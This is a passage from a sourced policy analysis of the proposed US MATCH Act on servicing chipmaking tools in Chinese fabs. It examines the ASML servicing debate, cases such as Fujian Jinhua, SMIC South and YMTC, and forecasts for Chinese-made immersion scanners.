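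If President Trump signed the House version at the end of December 2026, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension. That is 300 days at most, the same transition Bernstein assumed when it estimated how many more scanners ASML could build before a sales ban. The House version requires a report on steps to prevent stockpiling before any extension, but sets no such condition for the first 240 days.

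Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make most cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill's sponsors circulated a draft on 16 April that dropped the country-wide ban on the tools and softened the presumption against servicing licences. Existing US rules still restrict cryogenic tools for advanced fabs. Under the House text, Tokyo Electron would also need a licence to service one at YMTC, because the servicing rule covers nearly any foreign tool in a listed fab.

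The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The tracker lists it as amended, so the committee's final text may differ in places. In June Baumgartner offered nearly the same language as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In the first days of December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act to the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one, and its leaders had not released the text.

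### A licence or a ban

Eastland's sources said toolmakers such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. This matches the House substitute, which sets a presumption of denial for sales to listed fabs, but its main provisions set no such presumption for servicing.

The difference could be small. The substitute also requires the agencies to certify each year that sales licences face a presumption of denial, and that servicing licences "are reviewed under the same standard". Officials could read that phrase strictly, as a presumption of denial for servicing too, or leniently, as requiring only that the United States and its allies treat applications alike.

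Past practice suggests that a licence requirement can leave much business intact. The US government had approved about 85 per cent of the toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC that it had decided by late 2024. Those approvals came under rules that allowed case-by-case review for much ordinary equipment, and a future administration could be far stricter without a new law.

Both versions define servicing broadly, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, remote diagnosis, training, and even maintenance advice. ASML would therefore need a licence to send engineers to install scanners that are still in their crates. Any reserve of machines that CXMT and YMTC have built up would be worth less if their own staff had to assemble them.

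The House text also appears to require a licence for servicing immersion scanners anywhere in China, except in existing foreign-owned fabs. If the rule covered only advanced fabs, a chipmaker could have ASML maintain scanners at a 28-nanometre plant and then use them to replace worn ones on its 7-nanometre line. A country-wide requirement would let Washington cut off that supply of well-maintained machines, but it would also restrict fabs that make chips for cars and appliances.

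### If Washington refused

McGuire argues that China probably could not run its scanners without ASML and that a servicing ban would degrade its 7-nanometre output. Supporters of a ban also argue that allied firms earn money from work that American firms are barred from doing. ChinaTalk puts servicing in China at up to 25 per cent of a company's income, but for ASML it is only about 3 or 4 per cent of total revenue.

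The harm from a servicing ban would depend on which services a fab lost. The table shows who provides them now and who might replace those providers.

| Kind of servicing | Who provides it now | Who might provide it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance and calibration | ASML and Tokyo Electron staff in China, and subcontractors | Many of the same engineers, working for the fabs or for Chinese firms |
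| Specialised repairs | Sometimes engineers sent from the Netherlands or elsewhere | Former ASML specialists, for some repairs |
| Lasers and other worn parts | Authorised suppliers such as Cymer and Gigaphoton | Stockpiles, second-hand dealers, unauthorised copies and Chinese firms such as Beijing RSLaser |
| Software updates and remote diagnosis | The toolmaker | Nobody with access to the source code |

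The critics' case is strongest for routine work. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China, as ChinaTalk points out, and those engineers would stay when their employers left. A fab could hire them at a higher salary. The bill requires a licence for all servicing of the covered machines, whoever does it, but the United States would find it very hard to punish a Chinese engineer working for a Chinese fab.

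Parts are harder to replace. ChinaTalk considers the bill too vague to show whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers if ASML had to withdraw, but the House substitute is clearer on this than the article suggests. The substitute lists deep-ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics among the components that agencies must consider for country-wide controls. It would also have the Commerce Department prohibit shipments of nearly all foreign-made items to listed fabs if the supplier's government did not act. Cymer is an American company, so existing rules already restrict what it ships to advanced fabs. Gigaphoton's lasers would fall under the bill if they contain American parts or chips made with American technology, as nearly all modern electronics do. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the law strictly requires, and it may be right about that.

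Published estimates have the machines declining quickly under a servicing ban, but they are poorly documented. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to be inoperable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says, without naming a source, that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months, a little slower than CNAS expected. Laser wear makes these figures somewhat plausible for a fab without spares. None of the estimates includes an observed case of an immersion scanner running without its maker's servicing.

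The estimates also describe different things, because drift can spoil the finest layers before a machine stops working. McGuire's claim that output would degrade therefore requires much less to go wrong than his claim that China could not run the machines, and it has better support. Fabs could reduce the degradation for a time by stockpiling parts in the months before the deadline.

### Would a ban help China copy the machines?

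According to IO+, some critics expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy scanners that ASML is no longer allowed to maintain. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous engineer, told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own scanners, and that the company could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and mine their data.

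China does not need a servicing ban to start reverse engineering scanners, because it has had hundreds of them and losing one or two would barely affect production. If physical access were the main obstacle to copying them, Chinese engineers would have overcome it years ago, but measuring a Zeiss lens would not enable them to polish one to the same standard.

ASML's Chinese engineers know how a scanner behaves after years of use, what fails first and how to bring it back into tolerance. They now have good jobs that depend on keeping that knowledge within the company, but a withdrawal would leave many of them looking for work at the same time. Chinese toolmakers could hire them, and would also gain customers, because fabs that could no longer rely on ASML would have much more reason to accept an inferior local machine. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

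Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee and co-sponsored the bill, rejects the argument that restraint would prevent copying. He told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would inevitably use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, a ban could at most change when that happens. The Hindustan Times, citing Bernstein, reports that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while ASML was still servicing its machines there. The increase supports his view that substitution was under way regardless, although earlier American restrictions probably caused some of it.

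### Memory supply

Critics also warn that the bill would worsen the shortage of memory chips. In the Hindustan Times's account, they argue that Chinese memory makers could not expand without new machines, at a time when the industry is counting on Chinese supply to bring prices down. A servicing ban would also affect the chips that CXMT and YMTC already make. The House text singles out both companies, whose shares of the world market are large enough to matter.

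Those market shares are the best-supported part of the argument. How much output the two companies would lose is unknown, and CXMT's profits are high enough that it could pay almost any price for spare parts and engineers. In a shortage, even a modest loss of output could raise prices far beyond China. Unlike an outright ban, a licensing system would let Washington approve servicing for memory lines while refusing it for SMIC.

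### The Dutch, ASML and Beijing

The Dutch cabinet has written to Congress to object to the bill, following a letter from the Dutch parliament. Its main objection is to Washington making the decision. The foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable", IO+ reported in November, and Jetten said it was wrong in principle for Washington to intervene in foreign companies. That objection applies to a licence requirement as much as to a ban. But the House text would let the Dutch government keep control if it licensed servicing itself, with the same practical effect as the American rules. Case-by-case review, which the Dutch government already favours, could in theory meet that condition if Washington accepted its decisions.

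The European Commission supports the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should coordinate export controls rather than have them imposed, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. Opponents of the bill have had little success in Washington. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, Ricketts told Politico that there would be no changes to protect European industry, and White House officials answered European complaints by saying the bill was Congress's idea. Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

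ASML's public case is mostly about money. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. This is several times what ASML earns from servicing in China, so the estimate makes sense only if it includes lost machine sales. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, so the estimate amounts to losing roughly three-quarters of its Chinese business.

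China has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism", tv3.lt reports. Under decrees adopted earlier in 2026, Beijing can severely punish a foreign firm that drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it. An ASML service contract with SMIC could fall under them. If Washington refused a licence, ASML would risk Chinese penalties for stopping service and American penalties for continuing it, which ChinaTalk says could include losing access to American technology. ASML could not easily build scanners without its American subsidiary Cymer, so it would almost certainly obey Washington. Beijing could then punish ASML, but that would make it harder for Chinese fabs to get the company's engineers back if the rules were relaxed.

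## What happened to fabs that lost their foreign suppliers?

No fab that makes 7-nanometre chips has yet lost all foreign servicing, so there is no direct precedent for a complete ban. Several Chinese chipmakers have lost part of their foreign support. Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker, lost nearly all its foreign suppliers in 2018, before it had begun full production, and had to shut down. SMIC's most advanced site and the memory maker YMTC lost their American engineers in October 2022 but could still use Dutch and Japanese ones. Both were expanding in 2026.

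### Fujian Jinhua

In October 2018 Jinhua was a few months from full production at a $6 billion plant on China's south-eastern coast. Jinhua planned to make 60,000 wafers of DRAM a month, but had only a pilot line producing about 5,000 usable wafers, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Its process technology came from United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that had sent about 300 engineers to work there.

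The listing took effect on 30 October. Jinhua's suppliers now needed licences, which officials would normally refuse, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018). DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* reported that most of the plant's equipment came from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Applied's staff left on the day of the announcement, and Lam and KLA recalled their engineers. Many Jinhua employees learned of the departures only afterwards, so there was little chance of a handover.

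ASML left Jinhua within days of the American listing and abandoned its work on a second production line. The listing did not clearly forbid Dutch engineers to maintain Dutch machines, and ASML declined to comment. UMC suspended its joint research with Jinhua on 31 October. More than 200 of UMC's engineers had gone home by early 2019, according to a Financial Times report carried by BusinessDay. By then Jinhua was running out of imported materials and expected to stop production by March.

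Jinhua ran short of materials, and it lost the people who knew how to increase production before its own staff had learned to do so. The plant was less than three years old, so its machines were nearly new and wear did not stop it. A source involved in the UMC partnership told the Financial Times that Jinhua had improved its yield more than outsiders realised but had "pretty much reached the end of the road".

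The criminal case makes it hard to isolate the effect of the export controls. The US Justice Department charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. A US official told the Financial Times that some Taiwanese engineers seemed to fear the legal risks of working at Jinhua. Some might have stayed if Washington had restricted exports without bringing charges.

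### Jinhua's return

Jinhua's plant stayed shut for more than three years. *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu) cites a late 2022 Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers were arriving to help restart it. Construction had resumed by December 2022, according to *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (Manners, 2022). Huawei reportedly wanted logic chips from the site, but by late 2024 Jinhua was increasing its output of DDR4, an older type of DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory makers are dumping DDR4 memory on the market*.

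An American judge acquitted Jinhua in early 2024. During the case the company argued that the listing threatened its existence, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware put Jinhua's output at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, with about 90 per cent going to Huawei. That is eight to ten times the output of the 2018 pilot line, but short of the original plan.

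Jinhua's recovery shows that a Chinese fab can restart after losing its original suppliers, at least on an older process. Jinhua makes its DDR4 on a 25-nanometre process, which is well behind the original US threshold for advanced DRAM. It is unclear where it got the machines for the larger line. It looked for equipment in Japan and South Korea after the listing, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura kept delivering throughout. Jinhua may also have used smuggled tools, so its recovery could combine permitted purchases, substitution and circumvention.

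Jinhua's 25-nanometre DRAM process almost certainly needs multipatterning on immersion scanners. DRAM labels roughly match the size of the smallest repeated features, and 25 nanometres is too fine for a single immersion exposure. If ASML never came back, Jinhua would be the closest existing example of a fab running such machines without their maker's support. Dutch rules would probably have let ASML return, but whether it did is not publicly known.

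### SMIC South

SMIC South, the Shanghai subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7-nanometre process, lost its American support in stages. Its December 2020 listing restricted equipment needed only for chips at 10 nanometres and below. In October 2022 the United States also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs.

Before October 2022, besides repairing machines, toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan factories, install equipment and solve production problems, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. After the rule took effect, Applied and Lam began withdrawing their staff. ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines, according to *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*,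 a Bloomberg report by Koc and Hawkins (2024).

SMIC kept using its American machines. Koc and Hawkins's sources said that it made Huawei's 2023 7-nanometre phone processor on Applied and Lam equipment, and some said it had bought that equipment before the October 2022 ban. This is the best-documented example of foreign equipment outlasting export controls. SMIC also kept improving its process, and the N+2 and N+3 versions reached the market after the American engineers had left.

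Many people doubted that SMIC could make these chips in quantity. In early 2024 US officials said they had seen no evidence of 7-nanometre production "at scale". ASML's Peter Wennink predicted that poor yields would keep SMIC from reaching commercial volumes if it tried to advance without EUV.

Later estimates of output differ. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called these figures conservative. But Nikkei's sources put China's total output of such wafers at fewer than 20,000 a month in February 2026, according to Design & Reuse (2026). Part of the gap may be due to production lines running below capacity. Output near Nikkei's figure would still be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target for AI processors.

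Counting Huawei's AI chips would not settle the disagreement. Huawei was also using a stock of chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, so its 2025 sales overstate what SMIC produced. The US government estimated that Huawei made no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while other estimates ran as high as 800,000.

SMIC's investors do not seem to expect its 7-nanometre line to fail. In December 2025 SMIC and several state-backed funds said they would invest $7.8 billion in SMIC South, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* described a reported plan to double 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. State funds may accept losses for political reasons, but they would have little reason to expand a line that nobody could maintain.

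The controls seem to have slowed SMIC. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips, most of it SMIC's, had grown only modestly since the 2020 listing. Bans on new tools could explain this even if poorer servicing had no effect. McGuire argues that allied tools and maintenance helped the most advanced fabs expand and improve their yields. If so, SMIC would have done worse without them.

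### How SMIC may have replaced American servicing

SMIC South has run for more than four years without official support from Lam. If its etch chambers wore out upper electrodes as fast as the older Tokyo Electron model did, each chamber would have needed 16 to 36 new ones in that time. SMIC must therefore have had a large stock of parts, found other suppliers, or replaced some of its American chambers.

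Some evidence suggests that Chinese fabs built up stocks. According to CSIS, the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb the machines and spare parts they had bought early. The US government also licensed some exports to SMIC and its affiliates after the 2020 listing. These could have included parts for American tools, though it is not known whether any went to SMIC South.

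Huawei provided some of the missing expertise. It hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA and sent them to help its manufacturing partners across China, according to *Inside Huawei’s mission to boost China’s tech prowess*, a Nikkei Asia article on KrASIA. Its teams attended chipmakers' technical meetings and advised on production problems. Nikkei Asia did not say how many of the engineers worked at SMIC South or how much maintenance they did.

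### The yield problem of 2025

An episode at SMIC may show how losing American engineers harms production. In May 2025 SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that an unexpected incident during annual maintenance had reduced precision and yield. SMIC had also found that some newly installed equipment did not perform well enough. First-quarter revenue grew by 1.8 per cent instead of the forecast 6 to 8 per cent, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Direct Coverage of SMIC's Earnings Call* (2025). Zhao expected the effects to last another four or five months. SMIC warned that second-quarter sales would fall by 4 to 6 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Top Chipmaker SMIC Warns Production Issues Hit Sales* (2025).

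Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* linked the maintenance incident to the American servicing ban, arguing that SMIC's own engineers lack the toolmakers' formal qualifications. It suggested another cause for the problems with new equipment: toolmakers normally assemble and test a machine before shipping it, but may skip this step when a customer wants it quickly. If that happened here, rushing to buy before the next round of controls contributed to the problems.

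The link to the servicing ban is plausible but unproven. SMIC did not blame the ban, and Zhao called the incident isolated. He also did not name the site. The ban covers only fabs that make advanced chips, so if the incident happened at one of SMIC's older fabs, American engineers could probably still have worked there. Advanced chips were a small share of SMIC's output. It shipped the equivalent of 2.29 million 200-millimetre wafers that quarter. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to make 45,000 advanced 300-millimetre wafers a month only by the end of the year, and even that would have been about 13 per cent of the total.

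Even if Tom's Hardware is right, the damage was a few months of lower yields and lost sales. That is much milder than forecasts that machines would stop working within a year, but ASML could still service SMIC's scanners.

### YMTC

YMTC, which makes NAND flash memory in Wuhan, lost its American engineers in October 2022, and the US added it to the Entity List that December. It was better prepared than Jinhua because it had begun removing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US control applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked full time on this effort, according to CSIS, citing Nikkei Asia.

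| Date | YMTC's capacity, wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 160,000 | Reuters, cited by TrendForce |
| Planned for end of 2025 | 225,000 | Reuters, cited by TrendForce |
| April 2026 | 200,000 | Reuters, cited by CNews' *Вопреки санкциям США сверхуспешный китайский чипмейкер построит два новых завода* (2026) |
| November 2026 | about 200,000 | Tom's Hardware |

YMTC grew, but apparently by less than it had planned. The earliest figure in the table is from two years after the listing, so the table cannot show whether output fell before then. It may well have fallen, since CSIS concluded that US controls had reversed some of China's progress in making NAND, though perhaps only temporarily. By early 2026 YMTC had recovered strongly. Its share of worldwide NAND revenue rose from 9 to 14 per cent in a year, although most of the chips it ships still have 160 or 232 layers,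 compared with 294 in its newest design.

YMTC began installing equipment in a third Wuhan fab in 2026 and expects it to reach 50,000 wafers a month by early 2027. CNews reported that Chinese companies supplied more than half of the equipment, including critical tools for stacking layers. It is unclear how that share was measured. Wccftech's *China’s YMTC Fires Back at US Chip Restrictions with Three New Fabs* applied it to equipment and materials together, and if it counts machines, the share by value could be much smaller. More than three years after the US added YMTC to its Entity List, the fab also needed foreign machines, which probably came from companies in US-allied countries or from earlier stock.

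YMTC's two older fabs are at least partly outlasting the controls, because they presumably still contain American tools from before 2022. Its new fab depends on substitute tools and, probably, permitted purchases.

Manufacturers increase NAND capacity mainly by stacking more layers, and the hardest step is etching narrow holes through the whole stack. Lam is a leading supplier of tools for this work, so YMTC's growth is good evidence that a fab can cope without Lam's engineers when Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers can still help. It is much weaker evidence that a fab can run scanners without ASML.

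CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, also lost American servicing in 2022, but it was not on the Entity List, so it faced looser controls on parts and tools. Its capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a report cited by Tom's Hardware. Chinese engineers have maintained some of its equipment. According to *China's memory chip makers ride AI boom to new power*, a Reuters article in The Standard, staff from SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, worked in CXMT's research area until June 2026, when CXMT ordered them out during a dispute with Huawei over prices.

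### Comparing the cases

| | Fujian Jinhua | SMIC South | YMTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | October 2018 | October 2022, after a listing in 2020 | October and December 2022 |
| Production at the time | Pilot line | 7-nanometre chips already on sale | Established |
| Foreign support left | Very little | Dutch and Japanese | Dutch and Japanese suppliers could continue |
| Process | 25-nanometre DRAM | 7-nanometre logic | NAND with 160 or more layers |
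| Chinese replacements | Few in 2018 | Some, but not for scanners | More than half of the newest fab's tools |
| Result | Shut by 2019; 40,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2026 | Production continued; estimates of its size vary widely | About 200,000 wafers a month in 2026 |

Jinhua differed from the other two in having no established production, almost no foreign support and a criminal case against it, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. Its later recovery suggests that experience was important, because it restarted with Huawei's engineers while still under American restrictions. But Chinese toolmakers had also improved by then, and Huawei was willing to buy nearly everything Jinhua made.

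SMIC and YMTC provide stronger evidence about American tools, because both have operated for more than four years without official servicing from Lam, Applied or KLA. This suggests that an advanced fab need not fail soon after its toolmakers leave. Etch tools would have been among the first to show trouble, since they use up parts much faster than scanners do.

Of the supplier losses SMIC has survived, the loss of KLA may be the most surprising, because a fab depends on inspection tools to notice when its other machines drift. McGuire says the five leading toolmakers make all of the world's advanced inspection and measuring equipment. SMIC could still get some help with measurement from ASML, and possibly from Tokyo Electron. Worse inspection might explain part of SMIC's low yields, but so could the difficulty of multipatterning without EUV.

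These results do not transfer easily to a ban on ASML's servicing. Etch tools and their parts have other suppliers, but a fab that lost ASML would have no comparable alternative for its most advanced scanners. SMIC and YMTC have shown that they can replace one group of foreign suppliers while another remains, which is easier than replacing all of them at once.

Hua Hong may provide the next case. The US letters of April 2026 restricted materials as well as tools for two of its plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026). At one of them, Fab 6, the 28-nanometre lines are already established, as YMTC's lines were in 2022, but the 7-nanometre research is at an earlier stage than Jinhua was in 2018. Unlike Jinhua, Hua Hong can draw on SMIC's process and may still be able to buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The effect on its output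 is not yet known.

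## Can Chinese-made machines and parts take over in time?

Chinese toolmakers already supply about two-fifths of the etch and deposition machines that Chinese fabs buy, and they make some replacement parts for American machines whose makers no longer service them. Lithography is much further behind. Chinese immersion scanners are still in testing, and the most detailed public forecast puts a commercial machine capable of 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s. Before then, Chinese scanners could prolong the life of the foreign stock by taking over easier work from ASML's machines.

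### The first Chinese immersion scanners

SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, since September 2025. Press reports compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Yuliangsheng scanner reportedly prints 28-nanometre chips with single exposures and would need multipatterning to reach 7 nanometres. Nobody has published its speed or overlay, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to production use.

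A year later, SMIC and Huawei were both testing the machine, but on less complex chips than the AI processors it is meant for, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). SMIC has bought some but still depends on ASML's machines for production.

Accounts differ on who builds the scanner. In July 2026 a Reuters source named Shanghai Aishengna as the maker. Aishengna is a state-owned company that had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older scanner maker. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, which carried the Reuters report, adds that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. In September the Financial Times said Yuliangsheng made the scanner. All About Industries suggests that Yuliangsheng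 develops the machine and Aishengna manufactures it, which would fit both accounts.

The output figures conflict too. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while the Financial Times's sources expected 12 by the end of 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five by late July.

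The Financial Times figure of 12 could be a running total. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by late 2025, so with Aishengna's five, only four more would be needed to reach it. The figure is also for "DUV machines", which might include dry scanners.

ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Five Chinese machines would be about 4 per cent of that, 12 would be 9 per cent and 20 would be 15 per cent. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. Reuters' source called the Chinese effort mass production, but JP Morgan analysts objected that making a handful of scanners does not show that they can process thousands of wafers reliably.

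### Foreign parts in a Chinese machine

Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses made by Zeiss, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Zeiss said it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said the lenses could be bought on China's second-hand market, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

If both statements are true, each lens came from an ASML scanner or from ASML's supply of spares. A Chinese scanner built around such a lens adds to China's capacity only if the lens came from abroad or from a machine that no longer worked. Either way, the lens is no longer available for repairing an ASML scanner. Yuliangsheng could perhaps build a dozen machines this way, but probably not hundreds.

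The laser is the other weak point. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at high power is difficult. Beijing RSLaser, the leading Chinese maker, has a 193-nanometre prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second, for 90- and 65-nanometre-generation scanners, according to Tom's Hardware. The lasers in most immersion scanners fire up to 6,000.

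RSLaser may have progressed further than that. SMEE said at a 2026 trade fair that its 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the final stage of customer validation, and a post on the Chinese financial site East Money says the scanner uses a high-energy RSLaser source. SMEE's record is a reason for caution, however, because one of its shareholders announced a 28-nanometre machine in 2023 and soon deleted the post.

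Most other components of the new scanners are Chinese, though some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have held back output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A finished scanner also needs photoresist and a machine to coat wafers with it and develop them. Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the world market for these machines in 2022. Chinese companies have less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion photoresist, so both Chinese scanners and the ASML machines already in China depend on foreign resist.

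### What a mediocre scanner is worth

At 20 machines a year, Chinese companies would need 17 years to replace all 343 scanners in the ASML fleet. But the fleet does not need replacing all at once, and most of it makes chips that are less demanding than 7-nanometre logic. A Chinese scanner that can print only 28-nanometre layers could take over work from an NXT:1980i, freeing it for 7-nanometre wafers or spare parts.

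Suppose 20 Chinese scanners each manage half the 1.5 million passes a year of a heavily used ASML machine. Together they could do the work of ten ASML scanners, freeing those ten for 7-nanometre production. The freed scanners could process about 23,000 to 37,000 wafers a month, more than the 20,000 or fewer that Nikkei's sources thought China was making in early 2026. SMIC probably has enough scanners now, so the gain would come later, as its best machines wore out.

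The same reasoning applies to dry scanners, which print the coarser layers. *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, in the state-run Global Times, reports SMEE's claim that its dry machines have run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory makers and have processed more than 10 million wafers. If each wafer was a single pass, one busy scanner could do that work in about seven years. That is a small total, given that ASML sold China about 157 dry scanners in 2024 alone. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a Chinese equipment executive recalled a customer whose SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in the fab. SMEE's newer machines may be better, but the only evidence is the company's own figures.

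### Forecasts of a 7-nanometre scanner

The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7-nanometre production will enter large-scale commercial use. It measures how long the same progress took ASML and its customers, and adds that time to a Chinese starting date. One estimate compares the Chinese industry with the world industry from its first DUV machines onwards, and the other matches China's best current scanner to an old ASML model.

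| Comparison | Time it took elsewhere | Chinese starting date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, early date | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7-nanometre production (2018) | 2002, when SMEE began | 2032 |
| Whole industry, late date | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first comparable machine | 2038 |
| Single machine, early date | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 scanners to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
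| Single machine, late date | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 scanners to 2018 | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |

The forecasts run from 2032 to 2038, with a midpoint of 2035. They depend heavily on which Chinese and foreign milestones the forecaster matches. SMEE built a prototype dry scanner with a 193-nanometre laser in 2011. ASML first sold one in 1998, 20 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre production. Matching SMEE's prototype to ASML's first sale would give 2031, but the prototype never led to commercial sales, so this match overstates SMEE's progress.

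ASML's pace may also be a poor guide to China's. No chipmaker needed a 7-nanometre scanner in 2007, so lack of demand explains some of the eight years ASML took to reach the NXT:1980Di. SMIC already has a 7-nanometre process, so it could go from scanner to production in less than the three years TSMC took. The AI Futures Project lists other reasons for faster progress, including former ASML employees, stolen designs, state money and AI systems that speed up engineering.

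However, ASML had Zeiss as an established lens supplier throughout, while Chinese companies have to develop their lenses and lasers at the same time as the scanner. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to try local scanners. A scanner maker needs data from real wafers to find its machine's faults, and a fab that supplies this data accepts lower yields. Lin argues that this reluctance would fade if restrictions left the fabs with no other suppliers, and that progress could then be much faster than expected.

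The Swiss bank UBS gave a shorter estimate in September 2026. It expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion scanners in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. It does not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade.

UBS and the AI Futures Project define success differently. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) describes the UBS milestone as high-volume production of immersion machines, which need not make 7-nanometre chips. A factory making dozens of 28-nanometre scanners a year would meet it.

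UBS compared patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that Chinese lithography is about where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion scanner. ASML's NXT:1950i followed four or five years later. If China took as long, starting from 2026, it would have a comparable machine in 2030 or 2031, in line with the bank's estimate. But the AI Futures Project's method, if it also started from 2004, would put a Chinese 7-nanometre scanner between 2037 and 2040. Even UBS's shorter estimate therefore gives no reason to expect one before the 2030s. Patents are weak evidence for either date, since a company can patent a laser long before it can build one that runs for billions of pulses.

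Chinese plans are consistent with this. A group of prominent academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, proposed that China's five-year plan to 2030 aim for stable production on a Chinese-equipped 14-nanometre line, but only trial operation of a fully Chinese 7-nanometre one. Taken together, this evidence suggests that Chinese scanners could be processing useful numbers of 28-nanometre wafers by about 2030 and 7-nanometre wafers by about 2035, though either date could be off by several years.

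### Etch, deposition and cleaning

Chinese toolmakers have made much faster progress outside lithography. Their share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in the three years to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites China's semiconductor industry association. Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is lower, at just over a quarter, according to the Hindustan Times. The two estimates probably cover different purchases, but both show rapid growth.

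| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers' share, 2025 | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and resist removal | about 50% | Naura leads the local market |
| Etch | over 40% | Naura at 14 nanometres, with early tests at 7 |
| Deposition | over 40% | Piotech on YMTC's NAND lines |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | No process named |
| Lithography | 18% | Mostly older chips and packaging |

The best evidence on Chinese tools at 7 nanometres comes from Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Two sources said that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, was testing etch tools on a 7-nanometre line at SMIC, after recently putting others into use at 14 nanometres. Reuters called this an early-stage milestone. Moving from 14 to 7 nanometres is a large step for an etch tool, because quadruple patterning leaves much less room for error in the width of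 each wall.

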